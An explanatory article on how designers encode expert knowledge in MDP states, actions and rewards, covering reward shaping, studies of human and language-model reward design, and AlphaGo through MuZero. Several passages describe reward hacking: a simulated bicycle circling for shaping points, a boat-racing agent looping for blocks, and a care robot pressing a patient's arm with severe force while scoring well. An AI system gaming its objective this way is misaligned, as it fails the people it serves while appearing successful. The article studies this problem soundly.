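# How designers build expert knowledge into the states, actions and rewards of sequential decision systems

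## States, actions and rewards, and why someone has to choose them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It has four parts: the situations that can arise, the choices open in each, the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, and a rule that scores what happens. Given all four, a computer can in principle work out the best choice in every situation. Engineers have used MDPs for search and rescue, planetary exploration and self-driving cars. The same model underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

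Someone has to choose the states, actions and rewards. The designer of a medical system decides whether a patient's blood pressure is part of the state, whether the system may recommend surgery, and how many points a patient's survival is worth. These decisions build expert knowledge into the system, and many real problems would be too large to solve without them, but they also build in the designer's mistakes.

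The vocabulary dates from the 1950s. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described "multi-stage decision processes", in which the condition of a physical system at any time depends on a set of "state variables" and someone must make decisions about the system at certain moments.

### The model and its equation

*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. A state is the description of the situation that the system uses to make its next decision. It usually combines several state factors, which are single variables such as altitude or blood pressure. The action space is the set of actions the system may choose from. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the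 number of points that action a earns in state s. A negative reward is called a cost.

The Markov property, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, is the assumption that the present state holds everything from the past that matters for the future. If a transformer that has run hot for three hours is more likely to fail than one that has just warmed up, the state must include both that the transformer is hot and how long it has been hot.

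A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its value in a state is the expected total reward from following it from that state on. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original size, and one point per step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 10 points. Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon.

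Write V(s) for the value of state s under the best possible policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is what the best action earns now, plus the discounted average value of wherever it leads. The best action is the one that achieves this maximum:

π(s) = argmaxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Nashed and colleagues mistakenly print the second rule as the argmax over a of V(s). V(s) does not vary with a, so every action would tie. The quantity in brackets, the action value Q(s, a), does vary with a. Zurek and Chen (2026) define it the same way in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, as reward plus discounted expected future value.

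A small invented example illustrates the equation. An electricity plant makes one decision an hour and has two states, normal and short of power. In a normal hour it can charge a low price, which scores 10 points, or a high price, which scores 8 because the designer penalizes high prices. People use more power when it is cheap, so the low price leads to a shortage in the next hour with probability 0.5, and the high price with probability 0.1. During a shortage the plant has to cut off a district. It gains 8 points for serving everyone else, loses 28 for the cut, and returns to normal an hour later.

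With γ = 0.9, the normal state is worth about 56.9 points and the short state about 31.2. In the normal state, charging the high price is worth 8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 56.9 + 0.1 × 31.2) = 56.9, and charging the low price is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 56.9 + 0.5 × 31.2) = 49.6. So the plant should charge the high price, even though it earns less in the present hour. With γ = 0, only the present hour counts, so the low price is better.

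### Planning and learning

If the designer knows T and R, a computer can find the policy without interacting with the real plant, which is called planning. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with any guess at the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 points falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds. With enough rounds, the resulting policy is as close to optimal for the model as the designer wants, but the calculation doesn't check whether the model matches the real plant.

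Often nobody knows the probabilities, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Reinforcement learning finds a policy from experience, or from records of states, actions and rewards, without needing a complete model in advance. The learner takes some actions because they look best so far and others to explore, and corrects its estimates of their value as rewards come in.

This means the designer does not have to specify the transition function, but someone still has to decide what the state contains, which actions are available and what earns a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from recorded behaviour, but the records consist of states and actions, so someone must choose those first.

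### A power plant, with numbers

Nashed and colleagues illustrate the model with a fuller version of the plant. It serves several neighbourhoods and should supply power cheaply, avoid outages, and limit excess power, though these aims can conflict. Excess power goes into batteries and slowly drains away. The state includes the excess, the current price (LOW, NORMAL or HIGH), each neighbourhood's demand, and whether the plant is meeting that demand. At each step the plant moves the price up or down and may shut off any combination of neighbourhoods, each of which gets either all the power it demands or none.

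They don't specify the sizes, so this example assumes ten neighbourhoods with five levels of demand each. Each neighbourhood can be in ten conditions, because demand at each level can be fulfilled or unfulfilled. Ten neighbourhoods therefore have 10¹⁰ combinations of conditions, and three possible prices raise the total to 3 × 10¹⁰ states, before counting the stored energy. Two price moves and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of neighbourhoods to shut off make 2,048 actions.

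A cruder plant might have three districts and two levels of demand. If each district has four conditions, there are 3 × 4³ = 192 states and 2 × 2³ = 16 actions.

| | Three districts, two demand levels | Ten neighbourhoods, five demand levels |
|---|---|---|
| States | 192 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Actions | 16 | 2,048 |
| State–action pairs | 3,072 | 6.1 × 10¹³ |
| Entries in a full transition table | 589,824 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
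| Time to try every pair once, at one an hour | 128 days | 7 billion years |

A laptop can run value iteration on the small plant almost instantly. A computer doing 10¹⁸ multiplications a second would need about three weeks for a single round over the large plant's full table.

The reason is that state factors multiply. Adding an eleventh neighbourhood to the large plant would multiply the number of states by ten and double the number of actions. Finer measurement has a smaller effect. Adding a sixth level of demand in all ten neighbourhoods would multiply the number of states by about six. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of factors and polynomially with the number of values each can take. Solving an MDP takes time polynomial in the number of states, so the time can still grow exponentially with the number of factors the designer includes.

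Bellman named this the curse of dimensionality, and it was a problem from the start. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, tabulated the points needed to store a value function at 100 values per variable: 100 points for one variable, 10,000 for two, a million for three, and 10¹⁰ for five. Three variables were too many for the machines of the day. They proposed storing a formula instead of the table. A polynomial of degree ten in five variables has 3,003 coefficients, which a computer of 1959 could hold. This method took more computing time and assumed that a polynomial of modest degree comes close to the true value function.

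### How much data learning needs

A learner faces the same growth in another currency. The cleanest results assume a generative model, meaning a simulator that returns a randomly drawn next state for any state and action the learner asks about. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that with rewards between 0 and 1, a number of samples proportional to

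N log(N/δ) / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

is enough to estimate every action value to within ε, with probability at least 1−δ. N is the number of state–action pairs.

They also offered a proof that no method can do much better. Zurek and Chen found gaps in the 2013 version. In the family of hard problems used in the proof, for instance, different state–action pairs share a hidden parameter, so samples from one pair carry information about others, contrary to the argument. Zurek and Chen proved the limit for finding a near-optimal policy when the learner fixes in advance how many samples to draw from each pair. They also showed that the simplest method, estimating the transition table from samples and then planning in it, reaches that limit up to a constant factor.

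The formula is therefore a guide to how design choices affect the amount of data needed. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the data. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100 and multiplies the data by a thousand, if the tolerated error stays the same. At 95% confidence, the large power plant needs about 63 billion times as many samples as the small one. A working plant would need even more data than the formula suggests, because its operators cannot put the city into any state they choose and observe what happens next.

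These are worst cases for a learner that starts with an empty table. A designer can use expert knowledge to avoid them. For example, an engineer may believe that a neighbourhood's demand in the next hour depends only on its own present demand and the price. With five levels of demand and three prices, the learner then has to estimate ten tables of 15 rows each, or 150 rows instead of 6.1 × 10¹³. But the engineer's assumption may be false. In a heat wave, demand peaks in all ten neighbourhoods together, and a policy that treats them as independent will underestimate the risk of a general shortage.

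### What the designer puts in

Nashed and colleagues turn this into a general argument. People who build an MDP mostly write down what they think is or will be true, whereas people who build predictive systems extract patterns from data they already have. They call choosing the states, actions and rewards "a structured way of encoding expert domain knowledge". The knowledge takes the form of assumptions about how the world works, what the system is for, where its data come from and which outcomes are the agent's responsibility. Nashed and colleagues argue that this knowledge is required to make problems tractable, meaning solvable with the available computing time, memory and data, but that the same choices are also a source of harm.

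The claim about tractability follows from the arithmetic, with a qualification. A problem of 3 × 10¹⁰ states has to be made smaller, but this does not require an expert to select the variables. Bellman and Dreyfus used polynomials, and neural networks now serve a similar purpose by fitting a value function to examples. These methods also assume, roughly, that similar states have similar values, but this is much less knowledge than knowing which variables matter in a power grid.

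The claim about harm rests on a hypothetical example of a plant. In 2023, Nashed and colleagues knew of no rigorous empirical research on the harm that deployed sequential systems cause, including who suffers it. Their example can show that these routes to harm exist, but not how much harm occurs through them.

If the state is missing a factor, the policy may be unable to distinguish situations that call for different actions. For example, two neighbourhoods may have the same demand, but only one has backup generators. If the state omits the generators, the policy can't tell the two apart and may cut power to the one without backup. Nashed and colleagues suggest adding the factor and reducing the outage penalty where generators exist. If the presence of generators never changes, the designer can build it into the reward function without adding any states. But whether each generator has fuel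 can change from hour to hour, so it has to be part of the state. Adding that yes-or-no factor for each of ten neighbourhoods multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

Merging neighbourhoods reduces the number of states, which makes the 192-state model easy to solve, but it also makes the available actions coarser. A plant that divides its customers into three equal districts cannot cut off fewer than a third of them, even when a tenth would be enough.

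The harm from a missing action is harder to notice. Suppose the designer lists only the prices LOW and HIGH. In some hours, NORMAL would have kept demand within capacity, but customers pay the high price anyway. More computation does not help, because NORMAL is not in the set of actions. The policy is still provably optimal for its model, so checking the planner's work reveals no error.

The reward function also measures cheap electricity, stored energy and a night without heating in the same unit, so someone has to decide how much each is worth relative to the others. In the two-state plant above, the penalty for cutting off a district was 28 points. If it were below about 6, the best policy would change to charging the low price and accepting an even chance of a shortage after every normal hour. Meter readings can't show whether the penalty should be 5 or 7. Nashed and colleagues observe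 that the system will always accept a bad outcome now in exchange for enough later reward, whatever that outcome represents. Whether one number can represent all values is an old dispute in moral philosophy.

The quantities on that scale are often proxies as well, meaning measurable quantities that the designer uses in place of what he or she cares about. The designer cares whether people have the power they need, but uses the plant's records of whether it met each neighbourhood's demand. When prices are high enough, households that cannot afford heating stop demanding it, so the plant can meet all the demand while people lack power they need. If the reward function weighs outages heavily and high prices lightly, a policy that prices people out of the market will score very well. Scoring well on the written reward while failing at what its designer wanted is called reward hacking. One safeguard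 is to use a measure from outside the reward function. Engineers can judge a truck-loading robot by counting the boxes in the truck, and the plant's designer could similarly survey indoor temperatures.

The last route requires no error in the model. Suppose the power lines to one neighbourhood, after decades without investment, fail in 10% of hours, while the lines to another of the same size fail in 2%. Power would have reached the first neighbourhood 90% of the time and the second 98% of the time, so at 28 points per outage, the expected penalty for a shutoff is 25.2 points in the first and 27.4 in the second. The policy always chooses the lower penalty, so it cuts off the neglected neighbourhood whenever shutting off either one would cover the shortage. An eight-percentage-point difference in reliability therefore puts all of these planned outages in one neighbourhood. Nashed and colleagues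 point out that this kind of neglect may correlate with race, in which case the policy would reproduce the racial pattern even though the model doesn't include race.

Wrong probabilities can also do harm. Nashed and colleagues do not usually count them as a design choice, because choosing the states and actions fixes the true transition function. That is reasonable, but the engineer who assumed ten independent neighbourhoods still made a consequential choice about probabilities.

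### Is the action space the easy part?

Nashed and colleagues consider the action space more straightforward than the states and usually less controversial, since it "simply represents the capabilities of the agent". A self-driving car, for example, can send only a limited set of commands to its motors. The researchers make an exception for hierarchies, in which one decision system sets tasks for another, but judge these rare in practice.

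This has some merit, because anyone can read a list of 16 actions and ask what it lacks, whereas a missing state factor leaves nothing to notice. But the paper's own plant is weak support for the claim. The missing NORMAL price is a gap in what the plant can do. The formal definition has another gap, which the paper does not mention. The price can only move up or down, so a plant that reaches the NORMAL price has to leave it at the next step. Adding a "hold" move would raise the number of actions in the large plant from 2,048 to 3,072. The rule that a neighbourhood gets all its power or none also excludes rationing, though this is a modelling assumption and rationing is physically possible.

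The actions also don't include repairing the lines, the one step that would end the unequal outages at their source. An electricity company can order repairs, but whether they belong among "the capabilities of the agent" depends on whether the agent is the plant's control room or the company that owns the plant. The designer decides which, usually by choosing what the project is about before anyone writes down a set of actions A.

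Their view therefore seems right where hardware fixes the list of commands, as with the controls of a car, but doubtful where an organisation fixes it. Drug doses, phone calls to patients and commands that a language model types into a computer will be harder cases for this view.

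## A simulated bicycle: hints added to the reward

In the power plant, every reward stood for something the designer wanted or wanted to avoid. Designers also use rewards to give a learner hints about how to reach its goal. Adding these hints to speed up learning is called reward shaping. The expert knowledge in a hint can be simple. Anyone who has ridden a bicycle knows that getting closer to the destination is usually a good sign.

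Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright while finding its way to a goal 1,000 metres away. A reward given only at the goal would represent this task accurately, but it would give an untrained program almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a successful ride takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and any mistake ends in a fall. A program choosing at random would reach the goal about once in a million rides, and until then every ride would score the same. Even after the first success, the simplest learning rules raise only the value of the last action before the goal. The values of earlier actions rise one step at a time over later rides.

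Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the result, in which the program "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point".

### What a lap is worth

In an invented example, a bicycle can ride in a loop through four places, A, B, C and D, which are 10, 9, 8 and 9 moves from the goal. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and the discount factor is 0.99. The designer adds 1 point for each move that brings the bicycle closer to the goal and 0 for each move away. Riding from A to B to C earns 2 points, and returning to A through D earns 0, so the bicycle gains 2 points per lap and ends where it started.

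With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 1.99 / (1 − 0.99⁴) = 50.5 points. Riding straight to the goal is worth 27.83 points, of which 18.27 are for arriving and 9.56 are for the hints. The designer could make the straight ride better than the loop by raising the reward for arriving above about 45 points. But with a discount factor of 0.999, the reward would need to be about 495 points, because later laps count for more.

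This explains why circling earned reward, but not why the bicycle circled near the start. A straight ride earns a hint on every move and a circle on only half of them, so the best plan in the example is to ride most of the way and then circle just short of the goal. The bicycle probably circled early because the program had not learned to ride straight. Cook later noted in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that a reinforcement learning approach had taken 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. A steady circle is a stable way to ride, and it still earned hints on half of the moves.

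### Hints that cancel out

Taking away a point for each move in the wrong direction would remove the profit from the loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule behind this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The hint for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer can choose any function of the state as the potential, and the hints won't change which policies are best.

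Klassen sets out the proof, which takes only a few lines. Under the original rewards, the action value Q(s, a) satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over the possible next states s′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

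The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the hint, so Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the problem with hints. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, because each round of value iteration shrinks the difference between any two guesses. The action values with hints are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The hints shift the value of every action in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so whichever action was best is still best.

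The same shift applies to the value of any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that the potential there be zero.

If the potential in the loop example is minus the distance to the goal, Φ is −10 at A and 0 at the goal. The move from A to B then earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 points, and the move from B to C earns 1.08. The moves from C to D and from D to A earn −0.91 and −0.90. Without discounting, the four hints would be 1, 1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero over a lap. With discounting, they don't quite cancel, and their discounted total over endless laps is 10 points. But the hints on the straight ride also add up to 10 points, which is −Φ(A), so circling has no advantage.

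| Value of each plan, starting from A | No hints | +1 for approaching | Potential-based hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 18.3 | 27.8 | 28.3 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 50.5 | 10.0 |

A potential is most useful when it is close to the true value function. If Φ(s) equals the best achievable value in every state, the new problem has a value of 0 everywhere and the learner needs to look only one move ahead. Designers who need a learner don't know those values, but they can often make a rough estimate easily. Klassen describes an experiment on a grid where each move subtracts a point and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. The potential was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, so a square 18 steps away had a potential of −22.5.

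Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these hints makes the same updates as one that gets no hints but starts with the potential added to its estimates. In effect, the designer supplies a first guess that experience can correct. Experience could not correct the +1 hint this way, because the extra points were part of the reward itself and the learner kept receiving them.

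### Which hints are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the rewards other than adding differences in potential or rescaling all the rewards may alter the best policy, unless the designer assumes something more about the problem. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Hints that are not differences in potential can add up to different totals on two routes between the same states, say 3 points and 1 point. If the route with 1 point of hints is better by a point on the original rewards, the hints reverse the choice. A designer who doesn't know the transition function cannot rule out such a pair of routes.

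Some other hints are harmless in particular problems. If the bicycle were on a track where it could not turn back, it could not ride laps, so a point for each move forward might do no harm. But the designer would be relying on knowledge of the track, and that knowledge could be wrong. DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing game, Coast Runners, in which the designers rewarded a program for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy was then to go in circles hitting blocks instead of finishing the race.

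The theorem guarantees that potential-based hints don't change which policies are optimal under the base reward, even if that reward is mistaken. If the power plant's base reward favors pricing poor households out of the market, the hints leave that policy optimal and might help the system learn it sooner.

The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. With the potential and discount factor used in the loop, a bicycle 1,000 moves from the goal earns 10.99 points for moving closer and 9.01 for moving away. Moving closer earns more, but both rewards are large and positive, so a program whose estimates start at zero will at first favour whichever move it happens to try.

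### How people write rewards

*Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports on 51 designers, of whom 48 were computer science students and three were experts. Thirty-two of the students each worked on one of two games and had 45 minutes to try each of three ways of speeding up learning: writing hints, simplifying the state by hand, and writing rules about which situations and actions were similar.

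One game was Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey on a 20-by-20 grid. The learner did better with hints from 15 of the 16 students than with none. Averaged over training, a catch took 45 turns with hints and 144 without. Fourteen students rewarded moves towards the prey and discouraged all others. The students did much worse at simplifying the state, which meant deciding which facts the learner could ignore. Only four of the 16 simplified versions beat the ordinary learner during training, and eight matched or beat it by the end.

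The other game was Super Mario, where 11 of the 16 sets of hints failed to improve on the baseline. Advice to move towards the target, which was nearly sufficient in Pursuit, worked poorly here. Moving right brings Mario closer to the princess, but it also takes him into enemies and gaps. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the time limit, since a single test took up to half a minute. The expert who worked on Mario without a time limit also reported needing much longer than the experts on simpler games.

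The problem persists even among people with more training in reinforcement learning. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave a small task to 30 people from four US universities, most of them doctoral students. A simulated creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

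Although 83% of the participants chose numbers that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, 53% chose numbers that failed when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the creature collects 0.3 points at a time there and could become thirsty on the way to the food. Like the circling bicycle, it earns more points by collecting a small reward indefinitely than by doing the task.

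Most participants (83%) said they set the numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Such a ranking belongs in a potential. If the participant had kept the true score as the reward and used the four numbers as potentials, the best policy would have stayed the same.

Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting, which here means that a reward function works well with one algorithm or group of settings and badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Each had dropped a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

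The 68% may overstate the problem, because a single bad result among three algorithms was enough to count. But a larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a learner did on the true score. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking at 0.8 (0.07, where 1 means identical order). A reward function tuned by trial and error may therefore stop working when the discount factor changes, even though the task is the same.

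Much of this tuning was unnecessary. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of the participants added hints. Newer algorithms have learned to steer a simulated bicycle to its target without such hints. Outside the laboratory task, 92% of 24 surveyed practitioners had used trial and error for their latest reward function, and published work on automated driving shows the same pattern.

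### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. In Eureka, a 2023 system that set the pattern, the designer gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's code, and the model writes several reward functions as programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round for a robot arm learning to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, and Eureka trained a policy with each for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward function, showed the model how the value of each part had changed during training, and had the model revise the function.

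Eureka needs a separate score to tell which policy is best. Such a score is simple to define for a button but hard to define for a task such as driving fairly. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to do without one in a racing game. They compared their system with GT Sophy, which races better than top human players and learned from a reward function that experts had refined over time. Their system started from one sentence: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

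In each round, the language model GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. A filter used a measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) to keep the five that agreed best with earlier judgments about which drives were better. The system trained a driver with each of the five, and GPT-4.1 compared every pair of drivers using video and driving data. A researcher then watched the winner and wrote comments for GPT-4o to use in the next round. After four rounds, the system gave a final driver a full training run. A full run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The 20 shorter runs together use roughly as much computing time as four full ones.

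Ma and colleagues ran this system ten times, along with two variants. In one variant, GPT-4o wrote a single reward function per round. In the other, a language model wrote the comments in place of the researcher. The final drivers started last in races against 19 of the game's built-in opponents. Drivers that spent too long off the track or touching other cars counted as finishing last.

| | Full system | One reward function per round | Comments by a language model |
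|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within the limits on contact and leaving the track | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Runs that placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The system could beat a reward function that experts had spent a long time on, but usually it did not. The tests used only one car and one track. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 earlier judgments to do clearly better than guessing, and each run collected at most 40.

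The last column best shows what the person still contributed. When a language model wrote the comments instead of the person, seven of ten runs broke the limits. Comparing two drivers was easier to delegate to a model. GPT-4.1 agreed with experienced players 74% of the time, while those players agreed with one another 79% of the time.

People also contributed knowledge before the first round by choosing the states and actions and deciding how to measure success. GPT-4o wrote the reward function from a list of the state and action variables, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge they took care to name and comment properly. The learning algorithm and its settings came from GT Sophy. The researchers measured sportsmanship by time in contact with other cars and time off the track, and took the limits from the worst figures among five GT Sophy drivers.

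That division has since partly shifted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes newer systems that also search over what the policy observes. The paper also introduces a method that uses a vision model's ratings instead of the benchmark's score. This method ranked above all but one of the published methods that used the score.

Its results on harm are less encouraging. In one simulated task, a robot scratches a patient's itch. A policy trained on a machine-written reward scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each robot had done its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark for simple arm movements (0.78) but only weakly for care tasks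 (0.36), probably because force is hard to see on video. A vision model judging the same video is likely to miss it too. A nurse would know to limit the force, but someone still has to write that limit into the reward or give the model a reading from a force sensor.

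## Go and Dota 2: how much hand-coded knowledge can be removed

Nashed and colleagues argue that designers need expert knowledge to make sequential problems tractable. The best evidence against this comes from games. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of programs for the board game Go, each with less human knowledge than the last. In the same period, OpenAI beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 with a program that still used a lot of hand-coded knowledge.

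In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. The state is the position, plus enough history to apply the rule against repeating positions. There are 362 actions, one for each point on the grid and one for passing. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. From one player's perspective, the opponent's replies are part of the transition function.

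### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used two neural networks that relied on handcrafted features of the position. One gave a probability for each move, and DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human experts. The other estimated who would win. A search used both networks to look ahead.

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and no handcrafted features. It has a single network, which takes in the stones and gives both a probability P(s, a) for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move with the largest value of

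Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and Q is the average estimate for the positions that followed. U therefore favours moves that have a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. After the game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of the search's tries that each move received, and its estimates towards the actual result. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so this training improves the network, which the next search then uses.

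AlphaGo Zero started with random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its network was also different, so this score doesn't measure how much learning from human games had held AlphaGo back. Silver and colleagues tested the changes to the network separately, using the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more.

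AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and features. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858 and won their match 89–11. The 327-point lead suggests that human knowledge was unnecessary and perhaps harmful, but redesigning the network raised the rating much more.

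A network of the same type, trained only to predict expert moves, predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It learned only late in training to play "ladders", capturing sequences that beginners learn early.

### AlphaZero and chess

AlphaGo Zero's designers still built in one fact about Go, that rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position. This let them turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero didn't use this fact, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) don't have these symmetries. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training separate copies of AlphaZero for Go, chess and shogi with almost identical settings.

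Chess was a harder test than Go of whether programs can do without handcrafted knowledge. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that nobody had found successful rules of thumb for Go, while game-specific programs had worked well in chess. The chess program Stockfish used many human-designed measures, such as king safety and pawn structure, along with a carefully tuned opening book. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

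AlphaZero also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. But it generated its games on 5,000 specialised processors and so had enough computing power to learn the same pattern eight times, which means the result doesn't show that the symmetries were useless.

Silver and colleagues report that they still gave AlphaZero the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. They also matched the network's layout to the grid of the board. In chess, the input also included castling rights, the number of times a position had occurred and the number of moves without progress. The rules depend on these facts, which can't be worked out from the pieces on the board, so the state would lack the Markov property without them.

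The designers also encoded each chess move as a starting square and one of 73 ways of moving, which makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 possible moves. Using a plain list of moves instead gave almost the same final result, but training was slightly slower.

### MuZero and learned states

MuZero removed the rules from the search. In Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the program learns three functions:

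- s⁰ = h(observations) turns what the program has observed into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) predicts the reward and the next hidden state after an imagined action.
- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state.

The search uses g in place of the real rules. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with what happened in real games and with the results of later searches. The hidden state need not resemble the board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct it.

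In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. It also learned 57 Atari video games from screen pixels, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. It beat the previous best program in 42 of those games. Planning helped less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores stopped improving beyond about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

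Schrittwieser and colleagues' claim that MuZero needs no knowledge of the rules is true only of its planning. MuZero learned by playing in software that contained the rules, listed the legal moves in the current position and reported who had won. The designers also gave it the last 100 positions in chess, instead of AlphaZero's eight, so that it could predict draws. That number probably comes from the chess rule that allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

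| Supplied by people | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games by human experts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Handcrafted features for judging positions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetries of the Go board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for simulating moves in the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal moves in the current position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score for the final result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

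A learned state could solve part of the missing-factor problem in the power plant. Given raw data from the whole grid, a program like MuZero might learn that backup generators matter. But the data must include the generators, and the generators must affect the reward. If the reward function scores all outages the same and the generators change nothing else it counts, they don't help to predict rewards, values or good actions, so training doesn't push the program to represent them. A designer who leaves people's circumstances out of the reward function may therefore also leave them out of the learned state.

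### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and collects gold to buy equipment. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that trained for ten months, mostly by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although its opponents had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

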